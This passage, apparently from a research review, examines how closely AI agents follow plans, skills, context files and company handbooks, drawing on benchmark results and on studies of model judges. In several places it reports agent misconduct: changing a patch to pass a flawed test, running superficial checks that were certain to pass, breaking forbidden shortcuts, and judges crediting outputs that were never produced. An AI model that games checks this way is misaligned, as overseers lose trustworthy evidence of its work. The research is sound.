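In the standard setting, Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1 followed the plan more closely in runs that fixed the bug than in runs that didn't, and the differences were statistically significant (*p* = 0.00001 and *p* = 0.032). DeepSeek-V3 did too, but the difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.60). GPT-5 mini followed the plan more closely in failed runs, though this difference could also be due to chance (*p* = 0.285).

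GPT-5 mini probably got this result because it adapted to the difficulty of the bug. When the bug report made the cause clear, the model often went straight from reading to patching and succeeded. On harder bugs it followed the plan more closely but still failed more often, so following the plan may not have caused the failures. Likewise, a positive correlation doesn't prove that following the plan fixed the bug, because a run that breaks off early will have low compliance and will also fail.

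Comparing the same bugs with and without the plan avoids most of this problem. All four models fixed fewer bugs without it. The loss was small for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, which tended to take similar steps anyway. It was large for DeepSeek-R1, which followed the plan least, so a plan can apparently help even an agent that follows it poorly.

Without a plan, GPT-5 mini fixed 34 bugs that it did not fix with one, and Devstral-small fixed 28. Most of this was random variation between runs, and the numbers fell to 4 and 16 when Liu and colleagues counted only bugs with consistent results. In the cases they inspected, an agent with the plan had written an incorrect reproduction test and then kept changing its patch to pass it. Without the plan, the agent skipped the test and wrote a correct patch, though Liu and colleagues warn that the model may have seen the solution in training.

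The researchers repeated the experiments on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark whose problems are less likely to appear in training data, to reduce the influence of memorised solutions. Compliance fell by about 13% on average. Agents gave up on reproduction tests early, and the DeepSeek models often went back and forth between reading and patching without reaching validation. The figure is rough because it comes from only 31 problems. The models could solve few of the 266 candidates, so the researchers kept only those that at least one model had solved with the standard plan. The result also doesn't show whether difficulty or unfamiliarity caused the decline. Research tasks tend to be both difficult and unfamiliar, so the decline is a concern even though its size is uncertain.

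### Whether agents open a skill

The agents in that study always had the plan in their prompt, but an agent given a skill first has to decide to read the instructions. In *OpenSkillEval*, Ying, Ai and colleagues (2026) put popular skills where agents could find them and asked the agents to make presentations, websites, posters, charts and data reports. In a sample of 100 tasks per agent, the agents opened the SKILL.md file in about 48% of runs on average. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the strongest models in the test, did so in about 20%.

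An explicit instruction to use the skill raised the average to 94%, and agents opened the file after 3.3 steps instead of 4.4. Even with the instruction, Claude Opus 4.6 opened the skill in over 95% of presentation tasks but in fewer than half of the chart and report tasks, which are the closest to research. Ying and colleagues interpret this as a strong model consulting a skill only when it expects to benefit. That may be efficient for a chart, but an agent has to follow a research protocol even when it judges it unnecessary.

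Ying and colleagues had a model split each skill into its intended steps and label each one as followed, skipped or contradicted in the agent's trajectory. Agents that had read the skill still skipped some steps and sometimes did the opposite of what it prescribed, whether or not they had been told to use it.

A later benchmark, *Skill-Use* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2026), tested eight newer models on 177 tasks with 79 real skills, each in two harnesses, Claude Code and Codex. It measured separately whether the agent opened the skill, how many of the required steps it carried out, and how many of the prohibitions it respected, with more important items counting for more. The table gives percentages for four of the models. The last two columns cover only runs in which the agent opened the skill.

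| Model | Harness | Opened the skill | Steps carried out | Prohibitions respected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 94.0 | 63.8 | 71.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Codex | 88.1 | 62.6 | 72.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Code | 97.2 | 62.5 | 72.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 96.6 | 49.0 | 70.9 |
| GLM-5.1 | Claude Code | 32.4 | 63.8 | 63.2 |
| GLM-5.1 | Codex | 70.6 | 59.9 | 61.6 |
| Qwen3.6-Max | Claude Code | 44.6 | 59.0 | 65.0 |
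| Qwen3.6-Max | Codex | 68.4 | 30.4 | 57.1 |

No model in either harness carried out more than 63.8% of the required steps after opening the skill. This figure is low partly because Han and colleagues dropped any requirement that a strong model would meet without seeing the skill. The remaining requirements show what the document itself adds, which the compliance score for coding plans could not isolate.

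GLM-5.1 opened the skill in only a third of runs in Claude Code, but when it did, it carried out as many steps as Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5.5 in Codex nearly always opened the skill but carried out only half the steps, a pattern Han and colleagues call "read-and-skip". Putting the full text of the skill in the prompt helped models that tended not to open it, but made little difference to how well they followed it. A researcher who pastes a protocol into the prompt can therefore be confident that the agent has received it, but not that the agent will carry out all the steps.

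Agents generally respected prohibitions more often than they carried out steps. Han and colleagues measured average compliance over a run, not how it changed during the run, so this result is consistent with Gamage's finding that compliance with prohibitions declines as the context grows. Their tasks included tempting but forbidden shortcuts, and even the best models broke more than a quarter of the prohibitions by weight. That would be a very poor record for a rule such as keeping the test data closed until the plan is written.

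The layout of a skill affects when agents consult it. In the SkillJuror experiment, Chen and colleagues found that agents mostly read a single long file near the start. When the same content was split across supporting files, the share of runs in which agents used the skill at several stages rose from 20.7% to 48.4%. Agents went back to the split files while building, checking and repairing their work.

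### Instructions that never come into play

A compliance rate can also be low because many instructions don't apply to the task. If a protocol describes what to do after a crash and no run crashes, the agent has neither followed nor broken that instruction. *Skill Coverage* (Tan, Huang and Sun, 2026) makes this distinction explicit by rewriting the instructions in 202 skills as 4,283 constraints of the form "When X, the agent shall Y". For example, when an agent adds calculated values to a spreadsheet, it shall use Excel formulas.

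A model then read each trajectory and labeled every constraint "pass", "fail" or "not covered". For example, a constraint to use formulas for calculated values gets a "pass" if the agent used formulas, a "fail" if it calculated the values in Python and pasted in the results, and "not covered" if it never added calculated values. The agent's claim in its final message that it used formulas doesn't count as evidence.

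The tasks came from SkillsBench, a benchmark that tests whether skills improve results. Across five combinations of model and harness, 39% to 46% of the constraints applied. Of those, agents satisfied 73.3% in runs that completed the task and 69.5% in runs that failed. A task had about 61 constraints on average, so roughly 26 applied in a typical run, and the agent broke seven or eight of them.

Compliance differed little between successful and failed runs, which suggests that the tasks' automatic checks mostly did not depend on whether the agent followed the skill. For Claude Opus 4.7, compliance was slightly higher in the failed runs. A researcher who sees a good final result therefore learns little about whether the agent kept to the method. A large share of the constraints also never applied, so a trial run with no violations may leave more than half of a protocol untested.

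Tan and colleagues also tried to find out whether breaking the instructions mattered. For failed tasks, they rewrote the skill to emphasise the relevant instructions, for example as a checklist, without adding new information, and ran the tasks again. On average, 16.0% of the repeated attempts succeeded, with 30.7% for GPT-5.5 and 7.0% for the weakest model. Some failed tasks will succeed on another attempt even if the skill is unchanged, and the 16.0% includes these successes, so the effect of the emphasis is probably smaller.

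### When the procedure is the problem

Agents sometimes have good reason to depart from a procedure. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) compared nine combinations of model and harness on 87 SkillsBench tasks. It examined trajectories to see which procedures agents used, skipped, adapted or supplemented with steps of their own. The paper doesn't report how often each happened, but its cases show how a procedure can help one agent and hold back another.

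One task, scheduling exams, allowed several methods, but the skills prioritised integer programming, which searches for an exact optimum. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved the task in all three attempts without the skills and ran out of time in all three with them. In one failed attempt, it left terms out of the formula it was optimising, corrected the formula, and then spent the remaining time debugging the search. GPT-5.5 succeeded in all three attempts with the same skills. In one, its solver also stopped early, but the model switched to an approximate method that the task allowed and checked the final files before submitting them.

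A strict audit might mark GPT-5.5 down for that switch, even though it saved the run. Liu and colleagues recommend using compliance scores as a warning signal rather than a target to maximise. In research, however, switching methods after seeing the results can invalidate an analysis. A protocol can address both concerns by stating which methods the agent may change and requiring it to report every change.

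The same skills raised the success rate in some combinations and lowered it in others on 32 of the 87 tasks, not just the exam task. Some of these reversals must be due to chance, since each condition had only three attempts per task. Similarly, Han and colleagues found that runs completed less of the task when they followed a skill only partly than runs by the same model without it, but completed more when they followed it closely. They suggest that an agent may commit to a prescribed tool or format and then fail to carry it through. But a run that goes wrong for some other reason would also look like partial compliance.

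Agents also have to fill gaps in their instructions. In one task on laboratory data, the skill could convert units only if the agent already knew them, so the agent had to infer them from plausible ranges for each measurement. It also had to remove incomplete records without guidance. An audit of only the prescribed steps would miss errors in this work, which could do as much damage as a skipped step. Agents can also apply instructions where they don't fit. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) reports that agents misapplied or ignored a skill's guidance in 10.0% of cases, often because they followed it mechanically after its assumptions no longer held.

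Cheng and colleagues also tested different ways of organising several skills for one task. GPT-5.5 in Codex succeeded in 52.0% of attempts with the skills alone and 52.9% when it was also told what order to use them in. Success rose to 58.5% with instructions that named the file each step should produce and the later steps that depended on it. In one task, the agent had to extract dates and totals from photographs of receipts. It failed every attempt until the instructions required it to save the recognised text and the extracted fields as separate files. It could then compare the two, correct the fields and rebuild the spreadsheet. The other two models also did better with named files than with an order alone. In research, a person can also use the intermediate files later to check that each step took place.

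### How far to trust a model as judge

Reading thousands of trajectories by hand is impractical, so most of these audits use a language model to decide whether the agent complied. The reliability of that model's judgments limits what the results can show.

Tan and colleagues compared the labels from their judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, with human labels on 359 pairs of a constraint and a trajectory. Two human annotators chose the same label for 95.5% of pairs (kappa 0.92), so the labels were clear enough for people to apply. The judge agreed with the human labels on 81.9% of pairs (kappa 0.70). That is adequate for an average over thousands of labels, although such errors can hide real differences between groups. It is poor for a verdict on a single run, because a judge with this error rate would get about five requirements wrong on a protocol with 30.

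Judges also give inconsistent scores to the same run. Han and colleagues had GPT-5.4 score the same 83 runs three times. The scores for required steps had an *intraclass correlation* of 0.60, so about 40% of the variation came from the judge and the rest from real differences between runs. The correlation was 0.47 for prohibitions. Averages over about a hundred tasks per model were stable enough to rank most models, but a single run's score typically changed by more than a tenth of the scale between scorings.

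Much of the difficulty seems to come from the length of the record. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared three model judges with human labels for 200 runs of coding agents. The judges agreed well with people on narrow questions, such as whether the agent had damaged its environment. They did poorly on whether it had followed its instructions, because this requires keeping track of every action in a long log. *ClawTrack* (2026) found much better agreement between Claude Opus 4.8 and three experts (kappa 0.85), almost as high as among the experts. But that test covered 50 individual turns, each scored on four detailed criteria, so the judge never had to follow a rule across a whole run.

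Judges are also more likely to make some errors than others. *BabelJudge* (2026) lists favoring longer trajectories, missing calls to tools that don't exist, and missing wrong values passed to real ones. Missing a wrong value would be serious in research, where an agent might run an experiment five times with the same seed and the log would look almost right. While building their benchmark, Han and colleagues found that judges gave credit to agents that had described a required output but never produced it, so they showed the judge only the finished files when the question was about an output. *SIGIL* (2026), which uses GPT-5 as its judge, similarly gives no credit for a requirement merely because it appears in the agent's prompt.

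The step labels in OpenSkillEval deserve extra caution. The judge, Claude Opus 4.6, was also one of the agents under test. Human reviewers found its scores for finished work reasonable in about 94% of cases, but they did not review whether the agent had followed each step.

Fixed rules avoid these problems where they apply. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) expresses a procedure as formulas about the sequence of tool calls, such as "every search must eventually be followed by a citation". A program can then check a trajectory against the formulas, and it will always return the same answer for the same trajectory. In a test of seven models on artificial procedures with up to 50 required calls, every model did worst on the overall order of calls. The tools had meaningless names such as "tool_a", so the models had no familiar routine to rely on.

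A researcher could check much of the five-seed protocol in this way, but not whether the agent made a real attempt at each of the three approaches. A person could judge that by reading the relevant parts of the trajectory, or a model could answer narrow questions about each approach, one at a time.

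## Trials with and without the document

An audit can show that an agent followed a document, but not that the document improved the work. To test that, researchers run the same tasks with and without the document and compare success rates. In some trials the document raised the success rate, by as much as 36 percentage points, and in others it made no clear difference or lowered it. Much of the variation seems to come from what the documents contained and how the researchers chose the tasks.

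### Skills written by experts

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 87 tasks from eight fields. The tasks included estimating flood risk from river measurements and building a pivot table in a spreadsheet, and nearly all would take a human specialist more than an hour. Each agent attempted each task three times with a set of expert-written skills in its working environment and three times without. The instructions never mentioned the skills, so the agent had to find them itself. Fixed tests determined whether each result passed.

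All 18 combinations of model and harness did better with the skills. The average pass rate rose 16.6 points, from 33.9% to 50.5%. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the weakest model, gained only 4.1 points, while GLM-5.1 gained the most, at 25.7 points.

On the flood task, agents without the skill tended to use a simple threshold or the wrong statistical distribution, and 1.9% of runs passed. With the skill, which named the distribution that the US Geological Survey uses and gave the function calls to fit it, 68.5% passed. Gains were largest in natural science (28.8 points) and smallest in software engineering (11.6) and mathematics (9.7), where models have presumably learned most of the usual procedures in training.

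Part of the gain came from code rather than instructions. A skill can include scripts, and on the task that improved most, from 1.9% to 94.4%, the skill supplied a script with suitable settings. An agent that runs such a script applies the right method without carrying it out step by step.

Agents did worse with the skills on 13 tasks. The largest drop was 7.4 points, or four of the 54 runs in each condition, so chance could explain many of these losses.

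Tasks with short skills gained more than tasks with exhaustive ones. Tasks whose skills were in the shorter half gained about 20 points, those with longer skills gained 14.5, and those with the longest gained 0.7. But the last group had only five tasks, and because each task had its own skills, the tasks with the longest skills may be those where instructions help least.

A fairer test is to rewrite the same skill in several ways. Xu and Wu (2026) did this for 30 of these tasks in *Skill Availability and Presentation Granularity in Large-Language-Model Agents*. One version contained only principles and decision rules, another gave a procedure, a third added a worked example to that procedure, and a fourth was a checklist of concrete steps. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash attempted each task five times with each version, five times with the original skill, and five times with no skill.

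Every version of the skill outscored no skill, by 26.7 to 36.0 points for GPT-5.5 and 18.0 to 26.0 for DeepSeek. The checklist scored 0.7 points higher than the principles for GPT-5.5 and 6.7 points lower for DeepSeek, and the worked example added 0.7 and 1.3 points respectively. These differences between versions could all be due to chance, since the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 8 to 16 points or more. So there is little reason to expect better results from turning a protocol's principles into a checklist. A checklist may still make agents skip fewer steps, but Xu and Wu did not measure adherence.

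These large gains come from tasks on which a skill was likely to help. Li and colleagues required tasks to be "significantly easier with Skills than without", and reviewers rejected those where the skill made no measurable difference. The skills were also unusually good, averaging 10.1 out of 12 on the researchers' own quality scale, compared with 6.2 for public skills in general. SkillsBench therefore measures how much a good document can help when it fits the task, and an average document should help less.

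*Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller gain on 382 workplace tasks. Experts reviewed how well each task fit a skill, but the paper doesn't mention requiring that the skill raise the score. Skills added an average of 2.8 points across 13 models, and this figure uses the better of two versions of the skills. The models had to answer in a single response without tools, which may also have reduced the gain.

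### Skills distilled from earlier runs

Instructions can also come from an agent's own experience. *Demystifying Agent Skills* collected successful and failed runs and made two documents from them. The first, which the paper calls workflow memory, was a cleaned-up record of what the agents had done. The second was a skill that condensed this record into a procedure. Agents then attempted the tasks with the workflow memory, the skill or neither.

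In 528 matched comparisons, agents succeeded in 61.9% of cases with the skill, 59.1% with no document and 55.9% with the record. The skill's 6.06-point lead over the record is probably real, but its size is uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 11.36). The skill's lead over no document was only 2.8 points.

Good and bad skills had very different effects, despite that small average. The researchers tested two agents on three benchmarks. In all six combinations, agents did better with skills made only from successful runs than with no document, and worse with skills made only from failed runs. On Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, Codex succeeded in 59.4% of attempts with no document, 75.5% with a skill from successes and 51.6% with a skill from failures.

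The raw record did badly partly because it was long. It included dead ends and debugging along with the useful steps, and agents ran out of time in 10.6% of runs with it, compared with 4.4% with the skill and 1.7% with no document. Researchers who want to guide an agent with the log of a previous project may therefore get better results by condensing it before adding it to the prompt.

A language model also compared the trajectories to judge how the skills had helped. In 65.7% of cases, it judged that the skill had given the agent a procedure to follow, such as an order of steps or a plan for checking the result. It attributed only 4.5% to new facts. The changes in failure rates are consistent with this. Failures to set up the environment fell from 5.3% of runs without a document to 0.2% with a skill, and outputs in the wrong format fell from 7.4% to 3.2%. Errors in the algorithm fell only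 slightly, from 8.3% to 7.4%.

The figure for new facts probably doesn't apply to documents written by experts. A skill distilled from agents' own runs can contain little that the agents couldn't have found out themselves, whereas the flood skill supplied a method that they nearly always missed. The 65.7% also depends on a model's judgment of why a run went well, which is harder to check than whether a step took place.

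Not every procedure helps. On 26 Terminal-Bench 2 tasks, agents with a short plan derived only from the task's instructions succeeded in 47.7% of attempts, compared with 79.2% for agents with a skill. The plan contained little that the agents could not have worked out from the instructions.

Li and colleagues had three agents write skills before attempting the task, and their pass rates were 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no skill. This is limited evidence against model-written instructions, because many of the agents whose runs the researchers inspected never opened the new skills. In one harness, writing the skills also used up effort in the same run as the task. The agents had to write the skills without solving the task, so they had no successful run to learn from.

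### Context files

In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested context files with four models, including Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.2 in Codex. They collected 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python projects whose developers had written such files, and added 300 standard bug-fixing tasks from projects without them. For both sets, they also had the agents generate context files by running the tools' recommended commands.

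The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4 points on average. The generated files lowered it by 2 points on the same tasks and by 0.5 points on the standard ones. None of these changes was statistically significant, but the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones. Generated files also raised costs by 20% to 23%. Gloaguen and colleagues wrote in the abstract of an earlier version of their paper that context files "generally reduce" success. The latest version supports only the weaker conclusion that the files don't generally improve it.

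With a file, the agents ran more tests, searched and read more of the code, and used the project's own tools more. For example, they used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never when it did not. Part of that difference arises because files tend to mention uv in projects that rely on it, but agents also used such tools less on the same tasks when the researchers removed the file.

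An agent can follow a file and do no better, partly because the tests check only whether the code works, so it gets no credit for following a naming convention or using the right package manager. The file may also repeat what the agent would have found anyway. When Gloaguen and colleagues deleted the projects' other documentation, the generated files raised success by 2.7 points and did better than the developers' files. Much of the generated files' content was therefore probably redundant when the other documentation was present.

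*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) found a further reason by examining failed attempts. The trial had 288 graded runs of Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.5, on up to 17 tasks from three projects. Agents received no context file, the full file in the prompt, or a set of topic pages to open as needed. Claude Code passed 25 of 45 runs with the full file and 24 without it, and Codex passed 29 of 51 with it and 30 without it.

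In the near misses that Khatri examined, the agents had designed or connected the code wrongly. On one task, the agent had to renew a login token before it expired, but it wrote code that retried after a failure. No fact in the context file would have prevented this.

Khatri's trial is too small to rule out a useful effect. By its own power analysis, it would miss a 30-point difference 43% of the time and would need 120 to 200 tasks to reliably detect a 10-point difference.

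One of the three files did change how Claude Code worked. It warned that the project's full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 3.67 times per attempt without the file and 2.44 times with it, and the average attempt took about 34 minutes instead of 45. The pattern may not hold up, because it comes from only five tasks and Khatri found it while looking for explanations afterwards. If it does, the agent followed the warning and saved time but didn't write better code.

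According to Khatri, Lulla and colleagues (2026) found that Codex agents finished sooner and produced fewer tokens with an AGENTS.md file, which seems to contradict the higher costs in Gloaguen and colleagues' trial. Khatri suggests that the studies may disagree because they tested different families of agents, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Gloaguen and colleagues also tested Codex and its costs rose too. The content of the files may matter more, since a warning about a slow test suite saves work and an instruction to test every change adds it.

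### Prompts that tell a model how to work

*Scientific Agents* (Kassis, 2026) tested documents that resemble a research handbook. They come from a public collection of 503 profiles, each describing how a member of one scientific or engineering profession works. The median profile has about 2,500 words on workflows, tools, controls, troubleshooting and reporting. The bioinformatician's profile, for example, requires a check for confounding between batches and experimental conditions before certain analyses.

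Gemini 3.8 Flash answered about 4,500 science questions with the matching profile and again with only the sentence "You are a helpful assistant." Its accuracy was 0.6 points lower with the profile (95% interval from 1.5 points lower to 0.2 points higher). A profile from an unrelated profession did about as well as the matching one, so the professional content made little difference. This is a weak test of a working method because most of the questions were multiple choice and the model had no tools.

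Kassis also gave agents 60 bioinformatics problems with real data files and analysis tools, and ran each problem three times per condition. The agents solved 46.7% with the profile and 56.7% without it. With the profile, they scored 11.7 points lower in the first round, 18.3 points lower in the second, and the same in the third.

Much of the loss came from runs that reached their token or time limit. Each run was limited to 600,000 tokens and 35 minutes, and the harness sent the profile again on every turn. A typical profile has about 4,800 tokens, so over 30 turns it would use nearly a quarter of the token budget. Agents with the profile hit one of the limits in 88 of 180 runs, compared with 61 of 180 without it. Among first-round runs that finished within the limits, both groups solved about 88%. Kassis warns that this doesn't prove the profile did no other harm, because the profile affected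 which runs finished.

Kassis did not check whether the agents applied the advice. They may have ignored it, or followed it and used up their budget on checks that didn't affect the answer. Kassis works for the company that publishes the profiles, so author bias is unlikely to explain the unfavourable result.

Dan Luu's *How well do agents use test/verification techniques?* looked at what the agents did as well as whether their programs worked. Luu asked Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol to write a program for the Zstd compression format and compared 26 prompts. One had no added instruction, and most of the others named a technique or tool, such as "Use test-driven development" (writing the tests before the code). Luu ran each prompt 80 times at each of two effort levels and counted a run as a success only if the program passed every hidden test.

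No instruction did dramatically better than the rest, and the prompt with no added instruction did well above average. Test-driven development did poorly, as did the testing skills that Codex recommended, including one from a collection with 250,000 stars on GitHub. A skill that Luu wrote to steer agents away from their usual testing habits did reasonably well.

The agents mostly used the methods the instruction named, but not in a way that would find errors. Property-based testing generates many inputs and checks that a general rule holds for all of them. The agents often generated invalid data, which tested little besides the rejection of bad input, or they checked a trivial rule. When they used formal methods, which prove facts about a program mathematically, they mostly proved irrelevant facts. When testing a feature that handles four streams of data, an agent might supply four identical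 streams, so the test would miss any bug that swapped them.

Many of these runs could pass a checklist audit, since the agent used the named tool and its tests passed. A research agent told to "run robustness checks" could likewise comply by choosing checks that its result was certain to pass. This would be harder if the instruction specified what a check must be able to detect. Luu does not say how often agents used a technique superficially, but reports similar results when agents implemented an email protocol.

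### Why the results differ

The table shows the change in success rate when agents or models had the document, in percentage points.

| Trial | Document | Tasks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Expert-written skills | 87 tasks chosen because skills help | +16.6 |
| Xu and Wu | The same kind of skills, original and rewritten | 30 SkillsBench tasks | +18.0 to +36.0 |
| *Demystifying Agent Skills* | Skills distilled from agents' runs | Command-line and SkillsBench tasks | +2.8 |
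| Belikova and colleagues | Workplace skills | 382 tasks, single response | +2.8 |
| Gloaguen and colleagues | Developers' context files | 138 coding tasks | +2.4 |
| Khatri | Full context files | 15 to 17 coding tasks | +2.2 (Claude Code), −2.0 (Codex) |
| Kassis | Profession profiles | Science questions | −0.6 |
| Kassis | Bioinformatician's profile | 60 bioinformatics problems | −10.0 |

The documents with the largest gains gave agents a specific method for a specific kind of task, often one the agents would otherwise have got wrong. The context files and profiles mostly offered general guidance or information the agent already had. A profession-wide profile also contains a lot of advice that doesn't apply to the problem but that the agent still has to process.

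Even a specific document can fail when the setting changes. Belikova and colleagues refined a skill for PDF files on project managers' tasks, which required summaries, and separately on data scientists' tasks, which required extracting data. Each version raised scores on the tasks it was refined on, by 11.7 and 6.2 points respectively, but lowered scores on the other group's tasks by 4.8 to 7.5 points.

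Length is a less certain explanation. Long documents did badly in SkillsBench and in Kassis's trial, but Gloaguen and colleagues found no relation between a context file's length and success. Their longest file had about 2,000 words, shorter than the median profile, and their agents did not have as tight a token budget.

The effect of task selection is harder to isolate, because no trial tested the same documents on both selected and unselected tasks. It could account for much of the gap between SkillsBench and the other trials. The SkillsBench figure is therefore a poor predictor of a research protocol's effect, unless the protocol also supplies a method the model is known to get wrong.

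### What success rates leave out

A higher success rate doesn't show that agents followed the document. In SkillsBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro in the OpenHands harness opened a skill in only 54% of runs but gained 19.0 points, while Claude Opus 4.8 in the same harness opened one in 84% and gained 8.4. So the gain doesn't closely track how often agents opened the skills, let alone how many of the steps they carried out. An agent may take one useful function call from a skill and ignore the rest. Similarly, DeepSeek-R1 benefited from the four-phase plan for fixing bugs even though it followed the plan poorly.

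An unchanged success rate also doesn't mean that agents neglected the document, as the use of uv shows. To measure adherence, researchers would have to compare agents' behaviour with and without the document, as well as their scores. For the five-seed protocol, they could count how many runs used five seeds with the protocol and without it. The difference would be the protocol's effect on behaviour, even if the conclusions were the same.

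A trial that grades only the score can make some useful research rules look harmful. An agent that looks at the test data while choosing its analysis may score better than one that doesn't, because it can fit the analysis to the answers. If a protocol forbids this and the agent obeys, its score may fall, but the lower score will be a better estimate of how the analysis performs on new data.

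## Benchmarks that grade agents against a long rulebook

Some benchmarks give an agent a rulebook and a job, and a run fails if it breaks a graded rule, even if the agent finishes the job. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) describes such a benchmark, built from 65 office tasks and company handbooks of 20 to 124 pages.

Claude Opus 5.5 has the highest current score on HANDBOOK.md, passing 52.3% of its runs, according to Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page, which lists the latest scores on all the company's benchmarks. In July 2026, the best of 30 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting, passed 36.2%. Most of the detailed evidence comes from those July runs and an earlier round in June.

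### How HANDBOOK.md works

Each task puts the agent in a fictional company with its own files, email and, in most tasks, a calendar and Slack. The request is short and ordinary, such as handling the day's unread emails according to the handbook. The agent has to find and read the handbook, which is a PDF, Word or HTML file with a median length of 37 pages. The handbook's rules depend on one another. For example, a dismissal procedure in section 12 may require a person named in section 4 and an email template from section 18.

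Experts in finance, human resources, insurance, logistics and medical billing wrote ten base handbooks. The task builders then altered the rules for each task. One version might accept a laboratory result for six months and another for twelve, or a version might let a different manager approve a dismissal. An agent that relies on a typical policy, or one it remembers from another task, will make mistakes. But the researchers did not run the same tasks with unaltered handbooks, so we don't know how many failures came from agents assuming a rule instead of reading it.

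Programs, rather than a language model, grade the final state of the files and services against 824 criteria. Of these, 592 check that the agent did something required, and 232 (28%) check that it did not do something it shouldn't have. In several tasks, the agent should put the case on hold, alert the right person and not take the requested action. A benchmark that checked only for finished work would count that forbidden action as a success.

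In one task, the agent must schedule exit interviews for departing university employees. It has to use the handbook and a board of tickets to work out who needs an interview, apply changes that the handbook's author sent by email, respect the employees' constraints and find free slots in a busy calendar. Three of the eight grading criteria check that the right interviews are at the right times. The other five check for side effects. The calendar, which started with 283 events, must contain exactly 286, and the mailbox, tickets and staff records must be unchanged.

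An agent that did nothing would meet four of these eight criteria, because it would leave the mailbox, tickets and records alone. It would score 50% if the criteria were averaged, but it would fail under the strict grading that Panavas and colleagues use.

The example also shows that the 28% overstates how much of the grading concerns the handbook's own prohibitions, since all five of those checks only look for unrequested changes. Because the programs grade only the final state, they can miss a verification step the agent skipped. An agent that approved an expense without looking for the manager's signature would pass if the signature happened to be there.

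### Scores and reasoning effort

The table compares the July results with the latest scores for newer models from the same developers, in percent of runs passed. Each model ran at its highest listed reasoning setting.

| July 2026 | Passed | Current leaderboard | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 21.9 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 52.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.4 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 47.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 36.2 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 47.1 |
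| Grok 4.5 | 15.8 | Grok 4.7 | 44.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 11.2 | Gemini 4 Argon | 36.6 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 13.5 | Muse Spark 1.3 | 33.9 |

In July, Fable 5 was the only model above 25%. OpenAI's best, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 23.5%. New models more than doubled most of these scores in about three months, so the July figures are weak evidence of what the best agents can do today.

In July, the higher reasoning setting raised Opus 4.8's score by 3.0 points, Sonnet 4.6's by 2.7 and Fable 5's by 2.0. It made no difference to GPT-5.5 and lowered GLM 5.2's score by 2.7. Panavas and colleagues suggest that extra reasoning helps when an agent has failed to draw an inference, but not when it has failed to read something. These differences are too small to support that explanation, though it may be right. Each configuration made four attempts at each of the 65 tasks, or 260 runs, so three points is about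 eight runs and could easily be chance. Chance can't explain the much larger gains in the table.

Training might explain some of them. Surge AI published all 65 tasks with their altered handbooks, and the researchers describe the environments as suitable for both training and testing agents. Altering the rules stops an agent from passing a new task by remembering an old handbook, but it doesn't help if a developer trains on the published tasks. There is no evidence that any developer did so.

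Surge AI also has a commercial interest in the results. It sells training data and environments, and it advertises its reinforcement-learning work on an NVIDIA model beside its account of the benchmark. A test that exposes a weakness in every leading model is good publicity for a company that sells ways to fix it. This is little reason to doubt the scores, because anyone can rerun the tasks and the grading programs. It is more of a reason to be cautious about the failure cases, which the company selected.

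### From whole runs to single requirements

A 36.2% pass rate sounds like an agent that mostly ignores its handbook, but it is compatible with one that follows most of the rules. Tasks have 12.7 criteria on average, so the compounding formula gives Fable 5's probability *p* of meeting a single criterion:

*p*^12.7 = 0.362, so *p* = 0.362^(1/12.7) ≈ 0.92

An agent that meets 92% of its requirements would therefore fail nearly two-thirds of its runs. By the same calculation, Opus 5.5 meets each criterion about 95% of the time.

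The June results allow a test of the formula's independence assumption, because Panavas and colleagues also reported how many runs would pass if one missed criterion were allowed. If failures are independent, the probability of missing at most one of *n* criteria is

*P*(at most one miss) = *p*ⁿ + *n* *p*ⁿ⁻¹ (1 − *p*)

Opus 4.8 passed 21.9% of runs under strict grading, which requires meeting every criterion. If it met each criterion independently with the same probability *p*, that pass rate implies *p* ≈ 0.887, and about 35% of its runs should miss exactly one criterion. About 57% of runs should therefore miss at most one, but the actual figure was about 46%.

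Some of this gap arises because the number of criteria varies by task, from 3 to 27. Using each task's actual number instead of the average lowers the prediction to about 53%. The gap is much larger for GPT-5.5, which had a strict score of 21.5%. That score implies about 52% with one miss allowed, but the model reached only about 32%.

The runs included fewer near misses and more cases of several failures than expected if criteria failed independently. One wrong decision can make an agent fail many criteria at once. For example, an agent that wrongly dismisses an employee also files a ticket and changes the staff records. Some tasks may also be harder than others, which would produce the same pattern. Results for individual tasks would help separate these explanations, but the paper gives only totals.

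If Fable 5's failures cluster in the same way, its failed runs contain more misses than the formula assumes, and its true rate per criterion is below 92%. The rate also treats all criteria as equally important, so an agent could have a high rate if it formatted every spreadsheet correctly but sent a confidential file to the wrong person. According to Panavas and colleagues, the one criterion that an otherwise good run misses is often a control, such as an approval or a hold.

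### Four patterns of failure

Panavas and colleagues read failed trajectories from several models and sorted most of the failures into four patterns. They don't report how often each pattern occurred.

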